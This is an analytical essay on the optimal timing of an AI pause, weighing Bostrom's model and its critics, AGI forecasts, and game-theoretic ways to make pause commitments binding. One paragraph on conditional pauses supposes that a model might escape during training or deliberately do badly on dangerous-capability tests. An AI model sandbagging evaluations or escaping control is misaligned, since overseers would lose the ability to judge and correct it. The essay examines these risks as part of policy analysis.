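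Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves every two years, and each year of waiting loses 2.5% of the value. The first year lowers the risk to about 14%, which raises the chance of success from 80% to 86%. That is an improvement of about 7%, well above the 2.5% lost. After three years the risk is down to 7%, and another year would improve the chance of success by only about 2%, which is less than the loss from waiting.

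The table gives the best pause for a starting risk of 20%, followed by the risk that remains at launch.

| Share of value lost each year (m) | Risk halves every 2 years | Risk halves every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.1 years (6.7% risk) | none (20% risk) |
| 1% | 5.7 years (2.8% risk) | 6.7 years (12.6% risk) |
| 0.1% | 12 years (0.3% risk) | 38 years (1.4% risk) |

Slow research makes the pause shorter when m is 2.5% and much longer when m is 0.1%. Two people who agree on how fast the risk is falling but use different values of m could therefore reach different conclusions, with one wanting to launch today and the other wanting to wait until the 2060s.

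### Whose losses count

On a person-affecting view, m is the share of people now alive who die each year and so miss whatever superintelligence would have given them. Bostrom uses 2.5%, because a constant yearly risk of 1 in 40 gives people 40 more years on average. But the risk of dying rises with age, and most people alive today will die decades from now. He also gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. So for a pause of a few years, the 1% row is more realistic than the 2.5% row, and the best pause is about six years rather than three or none. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they grow older, so this correction matters less for a very long pause.

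On an impersonal view, the people now alive are a tiny fraction of everyone who might ever live, so what matters most is whether humanity has a future. If that future could last for millions of years, a delay of some decades is a small loss. This is why longtermists, who think protecting the far future is one of the most important things people can do, can favour pauses of decades. Bostrom made a similar point in 2003, arguing that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk to humanity's survival. On this view, m is the yearly chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, destroys humanity's future when a safe superintelligence could have prevented it. If m were 0.1%, the chance over a century would be about 10%.

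Longtermists don't have to want a long pause, though. The 38 years in the table depend on the risk continuing to halve throughout. If researchers couldn't get the risk below 5%, there would be no point in waiting once they had reached that level. The pause might also create dangers, such as a war over enforcement or a surveillance state that outlasts it. If these raised m from 0.1% to 1%, the best pause would fall from 38 years to less than seven.

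In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed superintelligence against other threats to humanity and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". A few percent is higher than the final risks in the table's bottom row, but it would fit the row above if the risk were falling quickly. Binder also noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles. Better safety techniques may therefore not always make humanity safer, because they could persuade such people to launch sooner.

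Under this rule, the right moment to launch depends on the risk and not on the date, so someone who repeats the calculation a year later will get the same launch date unless they have learned something new. In theory, a person who followed the rule would not need a binding promise. But people are less consistent, and Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who decides to go in and then balks at the cold water. He worries that whoever controls the launch might think "not today" every time the date arrives, especially if no rivals are hurrying them.

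### The objections

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds this position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He is especially troubled that Bostrom wrote it, because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make people care about future generations. Häggström thinks readers will conclude that humanity should hurry, and he accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy retreat, since Bostrom can answer objections by saying he was only working out what follows from one moral view.

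The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit also predicted, in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, that people would quote the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan as vague support for going faster. Bostrom admitted that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. The widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the abstract, which contains both phrases, in a 2026 post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. In the abstract, Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and he states which moral view he is using. He says in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

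Häggström also notes that Bostrom sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a risk of 95%. This is true in the model that counts only lifespan, if safety research is making no progress. If later years count for 3% less, the recommendation in that case is never to launch.

#### Future people

Another LessWrong commenter compared the person-affecting view to the "deeply sociopathic" outlook of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing other people to avoid it. The commenter argued that, under Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view isn't his considered position. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth knowing what each part implies. He added that governments behave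 more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever exist.

That is probably right, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. A commenter on Bostrom's side pointed to falling birth rates, and to a survey in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that most people aren't longtermists, but it doesn't show how much they would give up to prevent extinction, and being willing to give up a little is enough to change Bostrom's results.

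One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In Bostrom's lifespan model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best pause for people who care only about themselves is 9.4 years. If they made the sacrifice, they could wait about 19.6 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. They would still expect to live for more than 800 years.

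#### What people want

Kulveit objected that ordinary people want more than a long and pleasant life. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Häggström thinks the average person, if asked, wouldn't accept a 95%, 20%, or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and people might answer differently if seriously ill.

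Bostrom replied that concern for one's children is a reason for a longer pause and concern for one's parents is a reason for a shorter one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also thought AI could help people understand the world, much of which is already a mystery to them. He said that not wanting the world to end belonged in the analysis he had set aside. Leaving it out creates a large gap, because people alive now can want humanity to continue, and their wishes should count even on a view that counts only them.

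#### Who gets the longer lives

Bostrom's model compares averages, which means very different outcomes can score the same. One commenter observed that the now-or-never calculation assigns the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option horrifying, yet anybody who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could carry on.

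Bostrom answered that he had never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable, only to show that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to that level. He also thought there could be a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same. His reply addresses the 97% figure, but his more elaborate models also allow launches at a risk of 20% or more, and the commenter's comparison applies to those too.

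Other commenters doubted that everyone would get the longer life. The treatments might go only to the rich, or the people who controlled the AI might use it to dominate everybody else. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and the others kept their 40, people would live 176 years on average after a successful launch. Launching would then raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77%, but nine people in ten would risk being killed and gain nothing. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves the matter outside the paper.

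#### Other ways to live longer

People lose less by waiting for superintelligence if they can live much longer without it, as Bostrom accepts. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if everyone became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, because people would then face no greater risk of death over those 50 years than they now face in less than ten.

Commenters complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough in research on ageing is, although he admits it could change his conclusion. Some wanted him to include cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but still gave no probability. He said that research on ageing had been slow so far, and that very few people sign up for cryonics even though existing methods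 might already work. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up medicine, and treated this as another reason to pause late.

In his models, the best length for a pause depends heavily on the assumptions. If AGI were available today with a risk of 50%, and the death rate had already dropped to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best pause would be 6.3 years rather than 1.3. If people were also less impatient, so that each year counted only 1.5% less than the one before, the best pause would be 14.9 years.

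#### Consent

Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches. Kulveit likewise complains that in Bostrom's version of the surgery, a social planner decides when to operate and the patient's wishes don't count.

Bostrom replied to Kulveit that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks could help them decide. He wanted to keep the question of what is best separate from who should decide. He expected the actual decision to come from a process that was neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

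That may be a good prediction, but it doesn't answer the objection. A patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence also risks the lives of everyone who said no. Häggström's majority would not solve this, because a healthy 20-year-old and a dying 80-year-old have good reasons to want pauses of very different lengths, and whichever of them is outvoted may die as a result.

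## Committing before anyone knows when AGI will arrive

Bostrom's calculations assume that everyone knows when AGI will be available, whether today or in twenty years. People deciding on a pause have only forecasts, and forecasters disagree about the date and about what would count as AGI. This uncertainty is a reason to start early, since laws and treaties take years to build, but also a reason to wait, since decision-makers will know more later. It may also make it easier for rivals to reach an agreement, as long as none of them knows who will be ahead.

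### Forecasts in late 2026

Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, so in late 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year his range was three to five years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, though other outlets have quoted him giving longer estimates. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

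Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, also of Google DeepMind, gives "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. He uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person typically can. Few ordinary people could derive general relativity, so the two forecasts are closer than they look.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives no date for AGI but warns that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, reports that Pachocki expects AI-driven research to be the cause. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by how well they predict text, using a score that falls as prediction improves. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence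 post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.7.

These scores are hard to turn into dates. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years before, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from reasoning. The scores then improved steeply in 2026, though Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits to having used little test text. Even if the curve is right, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

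Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The same adjustment would turn Hassabis's range into two to nine years. But we can't tell from 18 months of progress whether the adjustment applies to forecasts of AGI, which cover a longer period and a vaguer event.

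### How long it takes to get ready

Suppose a pause needs a law or treaty, inspectors, and a way to find large data centres, and that all of this takes L years to build. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that AGI comes before the pause is ready is

1 − (1 − h)^L

| Yearly chance of AGI (h) | 1 year to build | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
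|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 40% | 40% | 78% | 92% | 99% |

If Hassabis's range means an even chance of AGI within two and a half years, h is about 24%. A three-year project would then be more likely than not to finish too late.

Someone who can't decide between two rates should work out the answer for each and average the answers, because averaging the rates first gives the wrong result. With even odds on 20% and 2% a year, a ten-year project has a 54% chance of finishing too late. Using the average rate of 11% gives 69%, which is too pessimistic because it ignores the even chance that the rate is only 2%.

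The size of L depends on what kind of pause people want. Grace (2026) argued in *AI pause the case for ASAP* that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment it becomes necessary. One LessWrong commenter agreed, saying that supporters must first win over policymakers and the public and work out how to track chips. Countries must then negotiate, and negotiate again when the first round fails. They would then probably agree to start the pause two years later.

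Another commenter thought the US government could get about 80% of the way by telling the big American labs to stop and working out the details afterwards. The commenter cited recent government controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, as evidence that the government could act fast. Others replied that controls on releasing a model do little good if its developer can keep building the next one.

Both commenters could be right, since they have different pauses in mind. An order to a few American companies might take weeks. A verified agreement with China would probably take years. Arms-control talks between two nuclear powers have tended to take three or four years, and climate treaties a decade or more. A domestic halt could cover part of the negotiating period, and the second commenter suggested that the United States could threaten to restart if China refused to negotiate. But this works only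 while the American companies still have a lead, which the halt would use up.

### What people would learn by waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why waiting for information can be valuable. They considered whether to develop wild land when the development can't be undone and people will later know more about its costs and benefits. Leaving the land alone for now is worth more than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest, because it keeps both choices open. Economists call the difference option value.

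People on both sides of the pause debate can appeal to option value. Nobody could undo the launch of a superintelligence that escaped human control, which is a reason to delay it. But if Barnett is right that governments would keep extending a pause, a pause is also hard to undo, which is a reason not to start one. Option value most clearly supports building the means to pause, because a government that has them can still decide not to use them.

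How much people learn by waiting depends on what they watch. Take someone with even odds on a fast world, where h is 20%, and a slow one, where it is 2%. The chance of seeing no AGI for three years is 0.8³, or 51%, in the fast world and 0.98³, or 94%, in the slow one. If three years do pass without AGI, the chance that this is the fast world becomes

0.51 / (0.51 + 0.94) = 35%

That is a small change for three years of waiting, and the figure would take eleven years to fall below 10%. There was also a 27% chance that AGI would arrive within the first three years, in which case the information would have come too late to help.

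People can learn much more from tests of new models, and from incidents like those of 2026, than from the absence of AGI, though what they learn may be bad news. The calculation assumes that h stays constant. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, h is rising, and three years without AGI would not be very reassuring.

Kanchwala reports that Hassabis has argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better, because "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". This fits badly with his forecast. If AGI is two to three years away and good rules take about as long to write and put into force, waiting for a better understanding may well mean having no rules when AGI arrives. He has also reportedly warned that the industry is heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise safety standards, which sounds more like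 a reason to start writing rules now.

### Before anyone knows who will be ahead

The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it. They would have a selfish reason to choose fair rules, since they might end up at the bottom. Rivals in AI have a similar reason to agree on limits before they know who will lead.

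Suppose two developers are considering a limit under which whichever ends up ahead would lose 6 points and the other would gain 10. If each has an even chance of leading, each can expect to gain 2 points by signing. Once one is clearly ahead, it refuses to sign because it would lose 6 points.

A developer that thinks it is somewhat more likely to lead still gains by signing, as long as it puts its chance of leading below 10/16, or 62.5%. If both developers put their own chance at 65%, both refuse, even though they can't both be right. But a leader that fears losing control of its own system also gains something from the limit. If that reduced its loss from 6 points to 3, each developer would sign at any chance of leading below 77%, so the two that put it at 65% would both sign.

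This argument is stronger for people who expect AGI in thirty years than for people who expect it in three. Nobody knows which companies or countries will lead in the 2050s, but whoever leads today has a good chance of still leading in 2029. The commenters on LessWrong already assumed that China was behind. An agreement that rivals sign before they know who will lead also has to hold once one of them learns that it is winning.

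### Pausing now or agreeing to pause later

Grace wrote for people who want to pause at some point, but not yet. Many hope to have the most advanced AI possible to help with safety research during the pause. Others think that supporters of a pause have limited influence, enough to win a pause of perhaps a few months, and shouldn't use it before a pause would matter. They also fear a public backlash if a pause comes and no danger appears.

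Grace thinks an early pause would make a later one more likely. Many people don't support a pause because they think it is impossible, and seeing one happen would change their minds. Governments would also get some practice before a mistake could be disastrous. Grace argues that by the time everyone is confident that current models are dangerous, it will be very late to begin.

The commenters tested the claim about practice against the Covid pandemic. One doubted that countries are better prepared for a new pandemic than they were in 2020, because many people came to resent the restrictions. Another answered that most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research, unlike a lockdown, and that the pandemic taught governments how to produce vaccines very quickly. Practice seems to help when people afterwards think the measure worked. They might not think so after an early pause, especially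 if one country paused alone and China caught up. One commenter who took this risk seriously saw about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

The idea of limited credit makes most sense for a company or country that pauses alone, because it can wait only until its rivals catch up. In an international pause, no rivals are catching up, and one commenter knew of no one who thought such a pause was feasible but could last only a few months. People who want to save their credit should say which kind of pause they mean. As another critic complained, Grace's essay also fails to specify what "pause now" would involve.

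A reader of Grace's blog took a position between the two. The reader thought it urgent to work out how to verify a pause, but expected the best time for the pause itself to be more than a year away. On this view, much of the benefit that Grace expects from a first pause would come from developing a way to verify pauses, whether or not anyone used it.

That is also the most attractive form of conditional commitment. Its supporters expect evidence of danger to become clearer as models improve, so more people will accept a pause and the pause can last longer. People can also accept the principle "If an AI system would be very dangerous, don't build it" without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

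A conditional pause can fail if the test doesn't work in time. A model might escape while its developers are still training it, or deliberately do badly on the test. In 2023, supporters of conditional pauses thought both were very unlikely before a model was good enough to pass most of the tests then in use. They have had less reason for confidence since the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Even if the test works, better algorithms may soon let another developer build an equally capable model with less computing power.

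One remedy is to set the threshold low. A commenter in *Will someone write about the symbolic importance of the ask* suggested that even rudimentary attempts at deception should be enough to slow development further. But if a threshold has to be that low to be safe, current models may already have crossed it, and the conditional commitment would then require a pause today. Anyone who prefers a later pause should be able to name a trigger that hasn't happened yet.

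A promise to pause later may also make matters worse before the pause begins, because companies that expect it have a reason to borrow heavily and train the strongest models they can first. An immediate pause doesn't give them that chance, though in practice it would still need some weeks of notice.

### Three policies compared

Suppose the machinery for a pause takes three years to build. One government starts building today and pauses as soon as it is ready. A second also starts today, but pauses only when a test shows that AGI is near, and the test fails to detect this one time in five. A third follows the second's plan but starts three years later. If a pause holds once it has begun, these are the chances that AGI arrives without a pause.

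| Policy | AGI 20% likely each year | AGI 2% likely each year | Even odds on the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause as soon as possible | 49% | 6% | 27% |
| Conditional commitment now | 59% | 25% | 42% |
| Decide in three years | 79% | 29% | 54% |

The table leaves out what people lose by pausing too early, and pausing as soon as possible looks best in every column. In the slow world, AGI would still be fifty years away on average when the machinery was ready. A ten-year pause then would postpone AGI's benefits by ten years, and researchers would have only weak models to study. In the fast world, AGI would be only five years away, so an early pause would waste less.

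A rough calculation shows how reliable the test has to be. Suppose a pause at the right time adds 10% to the value people can expect from AGI, while each year of waiting loses 1%. Suppose also that pausing early adds no safety beyond what a well-timed pause would give. If relying on the test would delay the pause by one year, a government would save 1% compared with pausing at once, so relying on the test is worthwhile only if it fails less than 10% of the time. If the delay would be five years, the test can fail up to half the time. If the delay would be more than ten years, pausing at once loses more than the pause could gain.

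A conditional commitment therefore makes sense for people who think AGI is probably far away but aren't sure. They lose little by making one if AGI is far away, and they have it ready if AGI comes sooner. For people who expect AGI within a year or two, relying on a test saves very little time and could lose them the whole benefit of a pause.

All this assumes that the second government builds the machinery. If it signs a commitment and then does nothing, the commitment has become an excuse for delay. Its three years of building then begin only when the test shows danger, so the test is useful only if it gives three years' warning. The easiest way to tell whether the government is building the machinery is to see if it is spending money, for example on training inspectors or finding out where the chips are.

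### Whether short timelines favour commitment

People often treat short timelines as the best reason to commit now. That is right up to a point. Starting a year earlier lowers the chance of finishing too late by

h(1 − h)^L

For a three-year project, this is about 2 percentage points when h is 2% and 10 points when h is 20%. But it falls to 4 points when h is 60%, roughly the rate Legg's forecast implies, because AGI would probably arrive before the project was finished. An early start helps most when h is 1/(L + 1), which is 25% for a three-year project and 50% for a one-year measure. Even at 60%, starting a one-year measure earlier is worth 24 points. People with very short timelines should therefore hurry, but mostly with measures that take months, such as a domestic order to stop the largest training runs.

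They will also find it harder to get anyone to stop. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues against waiting for human-level AI before pausing. AI that good would be worth so much money that companies would lobby hard to keep going. It could also speed up AI research, probably more than safety research, because gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. If one person with a good model can do work that once took a team of specialists, secret research becomes much harder to catch. A developer that planned to use its lead over competitors for last-minute safety work would have to accept guaranteed losses to avoid a catastrophe that might not happen, while under great pressure to believe that it wouldn't.

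These are good reasons to prefer an early pause to a late one, but for people who believe AGI is near, much of the early period has passed. Companies have invested, negotiators have little time left, and the leaders know they are ahead. A company that expects to win everything within two years also has less reason to fear a bad reputation. If the same people had asked for a commitment ten years earlier, they would have faced less opposition, though hardly anyone would have thought it urgent.

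Political support could grow faster than these obstacles. The same essay notes that the public already dislikes AI and would dislike it much more if it took people's jobs, which might create enough support for a pause to outweigh the money. But dangerous capabilities may arrive before the job losses do. People who want to pause now prefer not to depend on the job losses coming first, and PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* adds that an early pause leaves room for imperfect enforcement and for algorithmic breakthroughs that regulators can't prevent. A pause that starts just before AGI would have to work almost perfectly from the first day.

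## What makes a commitment binding

Suppose the leading AI developer promises in 2026 to stop development as soon as one of its models can do most of its research staff's work. In 2028 a model reaches that point, and the company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Continuing would be worth about $20 billion to it. The staff also believe, perhaps correctly, that they are more careful than the rival that will take the lead if they stop. The company will probably break its promise, even though its directors meant it when they made it.

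### Why a sincere promise fails

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means preferring a plan when making it but preferring to break it later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that it can affect even policymakers who agree on their goals and know what their actions will do. In one of their examples, the government wants nobody to live on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never build levees there, but once there are houses on the plain, protecting them is the best policy. People expect this, so they build the houses and the government builds the levees. A law against building houses there would have prevented both.

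AI companies could treat a government's threat to halt them in the same way. If they expect the government to relent once thousands of jobs depend on a system, they have good reason to build it.

The developer's own problem is more like the economists' other example, patents. Inventors do their work because they expect a patent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if the government let anyone copy it. In 2026 the developer's promise may have persuaded rivals to hold back, researchers to join and lawmakers to leave the company alone. By 2028 the company has already had those benefits, and breaking the promise won't take them away. Nothing makes the directors of 2028 care about what people expected of them in 2026. Kydland and Prescott point out that this problem can arise even when each decision-maker considers the entire future, so having more far-sighted directors wouldn't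 solve it.

The directors may also change their minds for an innocent reason, because in two years they could have learned that the test was bad. To outsiders, this looks just like giving in to temptation, and the directors themselves may not know which of the two they are doing.

### Gaining by giving up options

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained how people can gain by limiting their own choices. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has saved $4,000 by making one of his own options worse.

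Schelling's account of promises is closer to the developer's situation. Companies benefit from their legal "right" to be sued because few people would lend money to a company they couldn't sue. Similarly, a rival may agree to slow down only if it is sure that the leader will stop at the threshold. A leader that can't bind itself can't make that deal, and both may end up in a race that neither wanted. If the rival slows down first, only the leader's promise has to be enforceable, but if they must act at the same time, both need a way to bind themselves.

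*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could assure its adversaries that it wouldn't use an overwhelming lead in AI to "trample" them. It distinguishes two ways to make such a promise credible. Costly signals reveal what a country wants, or change its incentives, by making some actions less attractive. Foreclosure guarantees make the forbidden action difficult or impossible. A developer would be sending a costly signal if it put up a large sum of money, and giving a foreclosure guarantee if it gave up the chips it would need to break its promise.

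A promise must be precise to be binding. Schelling warned that when a limit is vague, both sides may find it convenient to pretend that nobody has crossed it. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it hadn't worked out how much each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have checked whether it kept its word. Likewise, nobody can check whether a developer has kept a promise to "slow down" if it never said how fast it was going to go.

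### What a breach has to cost

If money is all that matters to the developer, it will keep its promise when

q × F ≥ G

where q is the chance that someone detects a breach, F is the penalty and G is the gain from breaking the promise. A breach worth $20 billion with even odds of detection needs a penalty above $40 billion to make keeping the promise clearly better.

Somebody must both detect a breach and make the developer pay. If there is a 50% chance of detection and then a 60% chance that a court enforces the penalty, q is only 30% and the penalty must be about $67 billion.

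A smaller penalty is enough to deter directors who fear an accident. Suppose the company is worth $200 billion and its directors think that going past the threshold carries a 5% chance of destroying it. That expected loss of $10 billion reduces what they gain from the breach to $10 billion, so a $20 billion penalty will deter them. Deterring directors who think the danger is exaggerated takes the full $40 billion, and they are also the people most likely to want to continue.

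If breaking the promise could bring AGI, the gain is probably far more than $20 billion. A company that expected to gain $1 trillion would need to face a $2 trillion penalty, which it almost certainly couldn't pay. Schelling noted that a contractor with no assets can't make a convincing promise to pay damages, and even the richest company is in that position when the gain is large enough. A company that controlled a superintelligence might also be impossible to punish. Preventing a breach of a promise about AGI, or catching it while it is under way, is therefore much safer than relying on a fine.

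### Reputation when the game may end soon

Companies and states keep many promises that carry no formal penalty for breaking them, because they will need each other's trust again. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other player gets less than 1.

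Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. Let d be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating now is worth 5, followed by 1 in every later round. Cooperation can last only if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

which is true when d is at least one half.

A player gives less weight to the next round if there may not be one, and AGI could end the game by giving one side a lead nobody can ever challenge. The table shows d for a player who also values next year 10% less than this year. A round lasts as long as it takes the other side to discover cheating and respond.

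| Yearly chance that AGI ends the game | Response after 6 months | Response after 1 year | Response after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

At a rate of 60% a year, roughly what Shane Legg's forecast implies, reputation can't sustain cooperation if cheating goes unanswered for a year. But it could if the response came within six months, so fast detection can partly make up for a short timeline.

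A larger prize for cheating makes cooperation harder. If cheating brought 21 points instead of 5, d would have to be at least 0.9, and only the top left figure in the table is that high. A known end date is even worse for cooperation. Both players would cheat in the last round because they would have no future cooperation to lose. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive therefore helps rivals cooperate.

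*Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, by the economist Pedro Dal Bó, found strong evidence that people in laboratory games with a random ending cooperate more when another round is more likely. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many such experiments and found that cooperation was more likely when the payoffs made it possible for self-interested players. Still, passing the test of one half doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a player who expects the other to cheat should cheat too.

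In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) apply this reasoning to two AI firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading system gets ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms sign no agreement, but each can be held back by the threat that if it races, the other will race from then on.

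Whether two rival firms can sustain restraint depends on the rate of disaster they would face in a race. Let a be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, b the rate at which they fall as its rival's capability grows, and g the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(a − b), lasting restraint is impossible, because each firm would rather race whatever the other does. Between that level and (1 − g)a, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above (1 − g)a, a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, so it no longer makes sense for both to race all the time.

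With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both. If firms can hide their newest systems, restraint between the cutoffs lasts only if rivals discover them soon enough, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

The model is probably too optimistic for people who expect AGI soon. It has no end point, so neither firm can win outright and escape retaliation. If AGI would give the winner permanent control of the market, the threat of a future race is much weaker.

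Schelling suggested breaking a large promise into small ones. If two people each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars, whoever pays first may find that the other doesn't pay at all. If they take turns giving a little, neither risks more than one small payment. Two developers could likewise reduce their largest training runs in stages, with each stage depending on proof that the other had completed the previous one. This won't help if the final stage matters more than all the others together.

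### From pledges to locked chips

The easiest commitment to make is a public pledge, such as the safety policies that AI companies have published. Schelling noted that staking one's reputation works only if people can see both the promise and the outcome, so a secret training run that breaks the pledge won't hurt a developer's reputation unless it leaks. The developer can also withdraw the pledge without anyone's permission, but may find it easier to reinterpret it, for example by saying that a test doesn't count because staff gave the model too much help.

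A corporate charter can turn the pledge into a rule of the company, and a trust can hold special shares that let its trustees choose directors or veto certain decisions. Managers then can't change course alone. But shareholders and directors can usually amend a charter if enough of them agree, and they often have the most to gain from doing so. Trustees may also lack information or be reluctant to confront the company they oversee. If they block a project, the researchers can resign and start a new company without a trust.

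A contract allows an outsider to sue, but the developer can pay the outsider to release it. Suppose the developer must pay a data-centre company $40 billion if it trains a model beyond the threshold, and training the model would earn it $20 billion. If the developer pays the company $10 billion to be released, both end up $10 billion better off than if the developer had kept its promise. Schelling saw the same flaw in the house buyer's bet, because the seller could pay the third party to call it off. His remedies were to bet with so many people that negotiating with all of them would be too expensive, or to use a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating. If the contract is between rival developers, a court may also treat it as an illegal agreement to restrict competition.

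A company can back a commitment with money in escrow, where a neutral holder keeps the deposit and pays it to someone else if the company breaches. Nobody then has to collect from a company that has spent its money or wants to spend years in court. The company loses the deposit only if someone notices the breach, so with a 50% chance of detection, a $5 billion deposit deters only a breach worth less than $2.5 billion. A $40 billion deposit that earns five percentage points less than it would in the business costs the company $2 billion a year. The parties who set up the escrow can generally agree to dissolve it, and the recipient has a reason to allege breaches that never happened.

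A developer or government can also hand the decision to an outside body. Ernesto Dal Bó recounts a similar idea in *Supermajority Voting Rules*. In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that a government tempted to let prices rise should appoint a central banker more averse to inflation than the public is, and let that person decide. For AI, this would mean appointing people who worry more about safety than the average director does, and accepting that they will sometimes be too slow. The body fails if it depends on the developer for its information, or if whoever created it can replace its members for giving an unwelcome answer.

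A company can't repeal a statute, and executives who break it can face prison, which deters people who wouldn't mind a fine that their shareholders pay. But the legislature can change the law, and the government can decline to enforce it. Schelling observed that American negotiators can hold firm if the law limits what they may concede and Congress won't meet in time to change it. That delay protects a promise for months, which may be enough when a developer is six months ahead. A company can still lobby before the next session, though, and the law doesn't cover a rival abroad.

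States can bind one another by treaty. Schelling thought a mutual defence treaty between a strong country and a weak one was best seen as a way for the strong country to give up "an embarrassing freedom of choice" about whether to fight in a crisis. A treaty on AI could similarly spare a president from having to decide whether to stop. But members could cheat or withdraw. Arms-control treaties typically let a member leave after a few months' notice, which gives the others some warning but may also be long enough to finish a training run.

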